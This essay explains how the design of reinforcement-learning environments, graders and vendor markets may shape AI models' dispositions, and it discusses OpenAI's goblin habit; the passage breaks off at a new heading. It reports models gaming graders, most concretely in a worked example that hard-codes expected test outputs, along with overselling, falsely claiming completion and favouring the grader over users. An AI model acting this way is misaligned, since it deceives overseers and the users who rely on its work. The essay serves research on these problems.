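# How the design of reinforcement learning environments shapes the dispositions of AI models

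## What an RL environment is and why its design might shape values

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of language models now run this process across large collections of simulated workplaces, such as code repositories, spreadsheets, imitation shopping sites and copies of office software. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. They trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

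Developers build these environments to make models more capable. Some researchers think the environments also shape how a model tends to act when nobody has told it exactly what to do, such as whether it admits failure, cuts corners or acquires more access than the job needs. In the strong version of this view, environment design is the main influence on a model's character, ahead of its pretraining text and any written statement of how it should behave.

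### Where RL comes in training

A language model usually goes through three kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers chosen by the developer. In RL, the model produces its own attempts and receives only a score for them.

The order can vary. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives one of the fuller accounts of such a pipeline. DeepSeek took one model, R1-Zero, straight from pretraining to RL. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the reward covered only correct answers and a required format. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand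 example conversations, then ran RL, more supervised fine-tuning, and a final round of RL.

### The parts of an environment

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts during RL training, including the tools it has, the files or applications it works with, and the effects of its actions. For example, a developer who wants to train a model to repair software might give it a command line, an editor, and a snapshot of a code repository (a program's files and their recorded history) from a point when the program miscalculated invoice totals.

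A task consists of an instruction within an environment and a grader that scores the result. Here the instruction is to fix the bug so that the tests pass. A grader can be any test suite, program or language model that turns an attempt into a reward. This one is a set of short tests that run the program on invoices with known totals and check its output. Two of the tests fail at the start and should pass after the repair; the rest already pass and should still pass afterward. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the score.

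Much office work has no such test. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), head of applied research at the RL company Prime Intellect, gives the example of an agent that handles a refund, where the completed transaction does not show whether the refund was the right decision. For such work, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader, usually a language model, uses to score an attempt.

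Practitioners don't all use these terms the same way. Brown counts the scoring rule as part of the environment, as traditional RL does. Barber and Denain count it as part of the task, and call the boundary between task and environment fuzzy.

RL might give a model a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike those of training. Saying that a model has a disposition claims less than saying it has values, because an observer can establish a disposition without settling what the model cares about, if it cares about anything. A model that cheats on the invoice tests has shown only a behaviour unless it also games the other checks it meets, in spreadsheets and safety evaluations as well as in code. Good behaviour in training does not reveal which disposition produced it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer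 and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose trainers always placed a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent reliably collected the coin, but it had learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

### How a reward changes a model

A score does nothing until an algorithm turns it into a change of weights. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method trained a second model, a critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO drops the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group:

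A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout, A is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. The algorithm makes a rollout more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Other terms limit how much the model changes in one step and how much it differs from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the model attempts the invoice task 16 times, the number of rollouts DeepSeek-AI sampled per question. Two rollouts repair the arithmetic. One opens the test file and adds a line to the program that returns the expected totals for the two troublesome test invoices, but the program still gets real invoices of the same kind wrong. The other 13 fail, so the rewards are three 1s and thirteen 0s, with a mean of 3/16, or 0.1875, and a standard deviation of √(3 × 13)/16, or about 0.39. Each pass therefore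 gets (1 − 0.1875)/0.39, about +2.08, and each failure gets (0 − 0.1875)/0.39, about −0.48.

All three passing rollouts get the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the hack from the repairs. The algorithm applies that advantage to every token of a rollout, so the model becomes more likely to open the test file, reason about what the tests expect and write the special case, just as it becomes more likely to track down the faulty line. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass/fail rewards the update points away from the average failing rollout and toward the average passing one, and that the group's standard deviation sets the size of the update. In the invoice example, the hack makes up a third of the average that the update moves toward.

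The same formula shows how much depends on the grader and on the difficulty of the task:

| Group of 16 rollouts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two repairs and one hack pass | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| The same rollouts, with a grader that rejects the hack | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Only the hack passes | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| All pass or all fail | 0 | 0 |

A better test suite would have changed the hack's advantage from +2.08 to −0.38. On a harder task, where the model finds no honest repair, the hack is the only rollout to pass and its advantage almost doubles. When all the rollouts in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. This is common. Bay and Yearick calculate that it would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. They also analyse two variants of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, which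 leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO, which discards groups with identical scores. Neither change would have stopped the hack from being rewarded, since both variants rely on the grader's scores.

Each such update is tiny, but over a long run the updates reinforce behaviour that earns reward across many tasks. An honest repair is partly specific to its bug, whereas reading the tests and finding the easiest way to pass them works wherever the model can see the tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, describes this as a selection process in which RL strengthens the patterns inside the model that lead to rewarded behaviour, and widely applicable patterns gain more than narrow ones. This is the basic reason to expect that graders and tasks could shape a model's broader dispositions as well as its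 skills. How closely real training runs follow this account is an empirical question.

### Four design choices

Designers influence this process in at least four ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Developers choose the environment distribution, which is the mix of environments and tasks in a training run and how often each comes up. A group of rollouts that all pass or all fail gives no training signal, so developers look for tasks that the model sometimes passes. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and a task might leave the mix once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The essay *We need to RL less* quotes a writer known as 1a3orn as saying that models therefore train largely on tasks they usually fail. A model trained this way that never meets a task where stopping to ask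 is rewarded could become disposed to keep going whatever the consequences. The variety of tasks may also affect what a model learns. In the toy simulation in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training made reasoning about the reward more likely to take over, though this isn't a finding about commercial systems.

Exploitability is the degree to which a model can reward hack an environment, that is, earn reward through a flaw in the grader or the setting without doing what the task's author intended. It has to be judged against a particular model, since a test suite that resists hacking by a weak model may not resist a stronger one. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness to reward hacking as their most important criterion of quality, and one described models that find the fix for a bug by looking up later versions of the repository. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural-network graders for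 reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and it used rewards based on human preference only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final RL stage. If many graders in a run accept hacks, the run rewards the model for searching for flaws, and the model could keep searching for them in work unrelated to its training.

Implicit incentives are harder to see because they can arise even when every grader works correctly. An implicit incentive is a pressure on behaviour that nobody wrote into the reward but that follows from what the reward does and doesn't measure. In one harmless case, the reward for R1-Zero didn't depend on language, and the model's reasoning drifted into a mixture of English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly worse performance.

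*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic adapted in November 2025 from a document for his colleagues, describes a less harmless possibility. He argues that if a developer trained a model on tasks like Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model runs a simulated business, the reward for making money over a long period would also select for acquiring resources and influence. A more mundane pressure could come from a grader that scores a model's final report without comparing it with the work, which could dispose the model to oversell. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes overselling in current models, along with stopping early and falsely claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks and tasks that are hard to check by program. This pattern is consistent with the grading explanation but does not establish it, since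 hard tasks also leave more room for ordinary mistakes.

The last choice, the wording of the task, matters because it determines whether a hack breaks the instructions. A model rewarded for hacks that its instructions forbid could learn that instructions do not bind it. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is permitted there, so that the behaviour generalises less to other settings. The original experiments in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on hacked code. Asking for the hack during training reduced hacking once the instruction was removed. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so a mere change of prompt does not explain the result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried the idea on arithmetic puzzles whose checking code the model could tamper with. Two small Qwen models exploited the loophole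 at rates near 100% in training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed a one-sentence hint from the prompt.

The effect of this one sentence is striking but limited. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, note that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite evidence that it protects only partly against reward hacking in RL. Because the permission is in plain English, a user can also include it in a prompt. In their fine-tuning tests of one version of the method, this made 12–32% of answers misaligned in the settings that allowed a comparison.

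### The argument that environments are the main lever

It is one thing to say that each of these choices could leave a mark, and another to say that together they outweigh everything else. The larger claim needs three premises:

1. RL makes up most of the training that matters for how a model acts.
2. What RL teaches carries over to situations unlike the training tasks.
3. The choices of environment designers settle what RL teaches.

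The most obvious evidence that RL strongly shapes a model's dispositions is the amount of compute it uses, but this is an imperfect measure. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that RL now uses at least as much compute as pretraining, on quite different data, so a model's character can drift from the one that earlier training selected. However, when RL compares responses within a group, compute spent on a group whose responses all get the same reward doesn't change the model's behaviour. Measuring one disposition after pretraining, after fine-tuning and at intervals during RL would give better evidence, because it would show when the disposition changes.

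Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints, saved copies of a model at successive points in training, from an RL run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The difference in style between the two copies measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's. This difference trended upward over the run, while the model's response to the other authorities stayed comparatively flat. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is good evidence that RL can move a disposition, but the run was aimed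 at capabilities and had no safety training, and the comparison does not show how much pretraining had already fixed.

In his essay, Hubinger argues that relatively small amounts of RL mostly bring out a persona that the pretrained model already contains, which suggests that pretraining determines much of a model's character. In late 2025, he thought the field was still largely using amounts of RL that small. Laboratories have continued to scale up RL since then, so the design of RL environments may shape values more now than when he wrote.

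To test whether lessons carry over, researchers need to evaluate a trained model in domains and with graders that were not used in its training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary RL run. The resulting model did better than a baseline with the same starting point and RL compute on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When the added conversations came only from health, behaviour improved outside health as well. This is a favourable case, because the conversations targeted the traits directly. A disposition may not spread as readily when it is an accidental result of training on a bug-fixing task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking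 RL Training* found that exploits learned in four environments with deliberate loopholes transferred only "in structured but limited ways".

Testing the premise about designers requires controlled comparisons that keep the starting model and compute the same and change one design choice. The OpenAI experiment did this for the environment distribution, and it supports the premise to the extent that a small change in the mix had a broad effect. It is just as important to train different models in identical environments, because if their dispositions then differ, the environments did not determine the result. Højmark and colleagues reported a hint of this when they checked their measure on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The tendency to side with the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but moved far less in Kimi K2.5. Redwood trained the two independently,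 so the contrast may come from the training and not from the models. There is also a theoretical difficulty, since several motives can earn the same reward and the reward alone does not select among them.

The design of an environment could shape a model's dispositions in ways its designers did not foresee. DeepSeek-AI did not set out to teach its model to mix languages, but its choice of reward allowed the model to do so. If design does shape dispositions, a different choice would have produced a different disposition. Showing this for a frontier model requires repeating a large training run with one thing changed, which few people outside the laboratories can do.

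## Who builds, buys and chooses the environments

Many companies outside the laboratories now supply environments for frontier training runs. Barber and Denain's interviews, from early 2026, are one of the few inside accounts of this trade. They interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing, who worked at environment startups, leading laboratories and "neolabs" (a trade term for newer AI developers). Barber and Denain quote them anonymously, and the sample is too small to estimate market shares.

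### The sellers

Some startups build little besides environments. Halluminate, a nine-person company in San Francisco, simulates finance work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says that four of the top five closed-source American AI laboratories are paying customers (Shao 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). He also says its annualized revenue is above the mid-eight figures (roughly $50 million). Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies with codebases, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

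Investors put money into several such companies during 2026:

| Company | What it simulates | Funding announced in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Office work | $43 million, March | Shao |
| Patronus AI | Settings for stress-testing agents | $50 million, June | Stanciuc |
| Bespoke Labs | Whole firms | $40 million, July, including an earlier seed round | Dina |
| Halluminate | Finance | $30 million, October | Shao |
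| Plato | Customer support, finance, HR, healthcare administration | $16 million, October | Stanciuc |

The older data-labelling firms are much larger. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-written examples and judgements, and they now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that Mercor's founder had already backed. Mercor said that its recurring revenue had reached $2 billion a year (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). In November it raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

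Mercor's revenue comes from all its data work, so it does not measure the market for environments. Nvidia, for example, reportedly paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for material by legal, financial and scientific experts, which Nvidia used in its Nemotron models. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*, which relays a report by The Information, does not say how much of this was for environments. The shift shows more clearly at Scale AI, once one of the laboratories' largest data contractors, which wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments, according to Shao.

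Laboratories also build environments themselves. One founder saw "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories set up their own data teams. Building in-house saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential, and in some fields, such as AI research, they already employ the experts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn data from its users into training tasks.

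The last group of suppliers consists of companies whose software the models are learning to use. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling for biology work, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help make environments or tasks, but do not know the details. If so, the partners' interests could affect the grading. For example, a shop and a shopper may disagree about whether an agent should have bought the more expensive item.

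Some people at the laboratories also have a personal stake in companies that sell to laboratories. Bespoke Labs' investors include Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Wu, individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also invested in Halluminate. These investments are not evidence that the investors choose their employers' vendors.

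### What they sell and what it costs

For coding, the usual product is a repository in a particular state, often with a single task, because another repository is cheap to set up. A copy of an office application costs more to build and might support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain give as examples a copy of Airbnb, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an imitation of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, where it must work out companies' growth rates. In both, the grader compares the agent's answer with the known correct answer.

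Mathematics and coding environments came first. Mathematics may now be shrinking, since its tasks are easy to produce and one founder thought training on them carried over less well to other skills. Coding tasks have moved from isolated bug fixes toward the full range of a programmer's work, including using the issue tracker and the code-hosting site. The interviewees expected the fastest growth in office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records.

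SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says laboratories outsource much of the copying of websites because it takes a lot of rote engineering and would slow them down. The quality of these copies varies. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have a language model write it and do little checking.

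Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though especially complex software tasks can in rare cases reach $20,000. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Barber and Denain. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter.

Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which gives laboratories a strong reason to share environments. If several laboratories buy the same task, a flaw in its grader could push all their models in the same direction, and comparing those models would not reveal the flaw. Wu's customer list makes such sharing plausible, but Shao does not report whether the four laboratories train on the same Halluminate environments.

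### Environment budgets and compute budgets

The best-known figure for the whole market is for planned spending. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. If all of that money went on tasks at the usual prices, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, far more than a laboratory's staff could read closely.

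One estimate of Anthropic's actual spending is far lower than the $1 billion discussed. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars a year and projects that it will grow three to five times going into 2026. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out in-house work and Wing led Bespoke Labs' latest funding round. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat the $1 billion as what Anthropic spent.

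Even the larger figure is small compared with the cost of compute, though how small depends on the year. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which drew on The Information, and $1 billion is about a quarter of that. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. At that rate, $1 billion would be at most about 8% of a year's compute spending for those purposes. The total then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You.

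OpenAI's figures are even larger. Barber and Denain cite a projection that the company will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on all compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, as Epoch AI notes.

These sums are a poor guide to how much the environments influence a model. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A contractor paid a few hundred dollars can therefore determine what several times that amount of compute reinforces. If the estimate is right, laboratories also have a financial reason to reject tasks that teach no useful skill, because such tasks waste the compute as well as the purchase price. But a task that teaches a useful skill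 along with a bad habit would still seem worth the money.

### How a task gets into training

A task first has to be worth paying for and possible to grade. One founder said that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected growth in office workflows for that reason. The task's pass rate must then fall within the range already mentioned, from 2 or 3% to about 70%. The upper limit is less certain because it comes from a single remark.

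In the invented example below, a laboratory wants to train a model to work in an accounts department, and the model tries each candidate task 64 times. The third column gives the chance that a group of 16 new rollouts would include both passes and failures, as GRPO requires.

| Candidate task | Passes in 64 attempts | Chance of a mixed group | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy totals from one spreadsheet to another | 60 | 64% | Dropped as too easy |
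| Match a month of invoices to bank records | 13 | 97% | Kept |
| Repair a currency error in the payment program | 2, both honest | 40% | Kept |
| Repair a tax error in the same program | 2, both hacks | 40% | Kept, unless someone reads the attempts |
| Balance the accounts when a ledger is missing | 0 | 0% | Dropped as possibly infeasible |
| Confirm with a manager before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed | 61 | 54% | Dropped as too easy |
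| Decide whether a customer deserves a refund outside the usual policy | No agreed grader | Unknown | Never built |

The pass-rate rule is meant to select tasks like invoice matching. The model can do this task, but not reliably, so it can learn from almost every group of rollouts.

The two repair tasks have the same pass rate, although the model has never honestly solved the second. A flaw in the second task's grader has raised its pass rate from 0% to 3%, just enough to get it into training. Among tasks that are too hard for the model to solve honestly, selecting by pass rate can therefore favour those it can exploit. A laboratory can guard against this by reading the successful attempts. It can also have a person attempt the task without seeing the solution, a check that one founder mentioned for tasks that models never pass. That check alone would not catch the tax task, since a person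 might solve it honestly while the model kept hacking it.

The missing ledger illustrates a different gap. The grader accepts only balanced accounts, so a model that correctly reports that it cannot balance them fails. An impossible task looks like a product defect, so a careful vendor would remove or repair it. If every vendor does so, the model almost never gets a task that rewards it for saying the task cannot be done. A designer could easily write a task whose grader accepts only an accurate account of what is missing, but someone would have to ask for it.

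The supplier payment task matters most for a model's dispositions. Its pass rate is 95%, so a laboratory that follows the 70% rule has little reason to keep it. Dropping a task with such a high pass rate makes sense for a skill such as copying totals, because compute is better spent on something harder. But a model that checks with the manager 95% of the time will pay without checking about once in 20 such requests, and some of those may be frauds. The model can still learn from the task, because mixed groups come up more often than for the currency repair, which the laboratory keeps. If the laboratory also kept the payment task, then in a group where 15 rollouts ask and one pays, GRPO would give the payment an advantage of −3.87, a strong push away from paying without checking.

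A laboratory might still train on such tasks, or it might use them only as safety tests. The pass-rate rule comes from discussions of how to make models more capable, and it need not apply to every part of a training run. A laboratory that does apply it to these tasks treats good conduct as a skill that the model has finished learning once it usually gets it right.

The refund case never reaches the filter because a vendor could write a rubric for it only after deciding how generous the firm should be, and reasonable managers would disagree about that. Coding has the same problem. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions might pass the tests, but only some make good engineering trade-offs. If a developer trains only on the tests, the reward doesn't account for those trade-offs.

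The filter also changes as models improve. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging frontier models. He means longer sequences of actions, harder reasoning and more files. Longer tasks give a model more chances to overstep its instructions or misreport its work, and give reviewers more to read.

Laboratories also care how tasks relate to each other. One researcher wanted tasks that gradually get harder, and another wanted tasks that resemble each other and use the same skills. Similarity between tasks presumably helps a model learn, but it also means that any habit that earns reward in one task is likely to earn it in the others, whether or not the designers wanted that habit.

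### Who makes which decision

The laboratory has the most control. As the customer, it can set the domain and the acceptable pass rate, decide whether to pay for exclusive use, and reject tasks with weak graders. It also decides how often each task comes up in training, when to retire it, and what other training the model gets. Because there are few large buyers, vendors have a strong incentive to build what laboratories ask for.

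Besides filling orders, vendors can help decide which faults laboratories notice. Halluminate tests frontier models on financial work and builds environments aimed at the weaknesses it finds. In August it released a benchmark of 88 tasks based on anonymised private-equity deals. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, and the best of seven models averaged 51%. In one task, the agent had to mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, following the latest instructions and changing only the provisions that were meant to change. Across the benchmark, agents left out required changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated information, all of which are faults in the finished work.

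Contractors hired for their knowledge of a profession often write the tasks and rubrics. One founder said that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more for this work than knowledge of machine learning. In a task like the contract markup, the writer decides whether an agent gains credit for pointing out that two emails conflict, loses credit for not resolving the conflict itself, or neither. An experienced lawyer may know which response a client would want, but has no particular reason to think about how thousands of such rewards could change a model's willingness to raise doubts.

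Language models do some of this work too, though how much is unclear. One researcher asked how a manager could make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs", which suggests that some do so without permission. Mercor's chief executive says that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. PYMNTS does not report what the models do, and pay for contractors may not count as salaries, so the ratio is weak evidence of who writes the tasks. If a model drafts a rubric and nobody revises it carefully, that model's standards for good work become part of the reward used to train the next one.

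Vendors often don't know how customers use an environment after the sale. RL is the main use, and an employee of one startup guessed that requests for RL environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But a laboratory can also collect successful rollouts and fine-tune a model to imitate them. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because large-scale RL is hard to run. Another founder, asked how much customers use an environment for each method, said it "would be pretty hard to answer".

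Whether a laboratory uses a vendor's tasks for fine-tuning or for RL could affect what a model learns about how to behave. With fine-tuning, a developer can pick one rollout and reject others that reached the same result by worse means, whereas RL reinforces every rollout that passes. A vendor that does not know which method the laboratory uses cannot predict what habits its tasks will encourage. The laboratory does know, but it may be buying tasks faster than its staff can examine them.

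### Correctness and conduct

Barber and Denain asked their interviewees what makes a good environment. The answers covered resistance to reward hacking, the right difficulty, a good spread of tasks and the trouble of keeping up quality at scale. None of the reported answers concerns the dispositions a set of tasks might produce. Resistance to hacking comes closest, since it keeps cheating from being rewarded, but the interviewees wanted it so that a high score would show that the model had solved the task. A grader can meet that standard and still give full marks to an agent that read colleagues' private messages while producing a correct spreadsheet.

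This is only weak evidence that nobody asks, because the interviews were about training for capabilities and laboratories may deal with character elsewhere. Barber and Denain note that people in the industry tend to treat two older uses of RL as separate categories, often with different people involved: RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. If laboratories divide their staff this way, those responsible for a model's character may have little say over its coding and office tasks. The OpenAI experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues shows that a laboratory can reward honesty within an otherwise ordinary RL run, but it doesn't show that OpenAI asks vendors to grade for honesty.

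Some newer products could make it easier for buyers to grade conduct, although the interviewees who mentioned them did not suggest them for that purpose. Interviewees described growing interest in tasks with several exchanges between agent and user, where a grader could reward the agent for asking a well-chosen question. They also mentioned environments with more than one goal at once, and tools that let researchers inspect and change an agent's actions.

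Plato already comes closer to grading conduct. Stanciuc reports that it checks both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including whether the agent followed the rules. The company presents this as a way to stop agents from gaming a test, but the report includes no independent evidence of how well it works. Much would also depend on which rules Plato's professionals think to write down. An accountant may not mention that agents shouldn't open the payroll file out of curiosity, because the accountant's colleagues already know not to.

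## Two reward signals that changed ChatGPT's manner

OpenAI has publicly traced two unwanted changes in ChatGPT's manner to the rewards it used in training. In one case its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and in the other an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Developers seldom publish accounts like these. Both cases concern conversation rather than coding or office work.

### A reward for nerdiness

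ChatGPT lets users choose a personality. For one option, Nerdy, OpenAI used a system prompt (a standing instruction the model receives before the user's message) to instruct the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. During RL, OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company did not know at the time that this reward gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures.

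The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4, when the increase was much larger. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.4 with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins 3,881% more than GPT-5.2 had, or about 40 times as much. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT told a user that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

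OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. A trend picked up from the internet should have been spread more evenly, so OpenAI suspected its own personality training.

To test this, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare RL training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That figure is a share of datasets, not responses, and doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

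Even a small difference in reward may have been enough. OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used, but under GRPO a tiny preference can matter. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question. Fifteen score 0.70, and the one that mentions a goblin scores 0.71. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the goblin answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Real scores also differ for many other reasons, which would dilute the effect in any one group, but over thousands of groups those differences would tend to average out and leave the steady preference for goblins.

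OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also turned up for people who had never chosen Nerdy. To find out why, the company tracked how often goblins and gremlins appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same factor. If mentions under Nerdy went from 1 in 100 responses to 10 in 100, for example, mentions elsewhere might have gone from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 800. The habit could therefore spread to every kind of conversation and still seem specific to the Nerdy personality.

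### From one model to the next

All of a model's prompts share the same weights, so an update that makes goblins likelier under one prompt can make them likelier under others. OpenAI also describes a slower route, through the text that its models produce:

1. The Nerdy reward gives high scores to playful responses.
2. Some of those responses contain a goblin, so RL makes goblins more likely.
3. Goblins appear more often in the model's later rollouts.
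4. OpenAI uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns to imitate the examples produces goblins even more readily, and its own rollouts can supply the next set of examples.

The fourth step matters most, because it can teach a model the habit without the reward that produced it. In fine-tuning, a model imitates the whole example, including parts unrelated to why someone selected it. Checking that answers are correct and helpful would not remove the goblins, because such answers can still mention them.

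The evidence for this route comes from GPT-5.5. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy conversations. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing the two words. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

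OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the model may have picked up the habit from its training data, from the old reward during RL, or from both. OpenAI does not separate these explanations. This matters because if the data alone can pass on a habit, removing a bad reward does not remove its effects from later models.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first noticed the goblin references. It then removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblin references immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction telling it not to mention a list of creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Mother Jones notes that Wired reported on this instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The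 instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI gave users a command to remove the instruction if they want the goblin references back.

This evidence is fairly strong for a company's account of its own mistake. The habit was concentrated where the reward applied, the reward scored it highly, and its frequency with and without the prompt rose together during training. But OpenAI does not report training two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, which would settle whether the reward caused the habit. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after Nerdy was gone, but this shows only that people had stopped using the prompt that elicited most of them. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data for later models, so a drop in those models would not show which change caused it.

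An earlier OpenAI model had also picked up a habit from a quirk in its grader. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Paul Christiano's team there trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model learned to steer its text toward a wedding party from every prompt the team tried, though these all came from a fiction dataset. That reward applied to every prompt in training, whereas the goblin reward applied to only one personality and the habit still appeared in the others.

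### A reward for pleasing users

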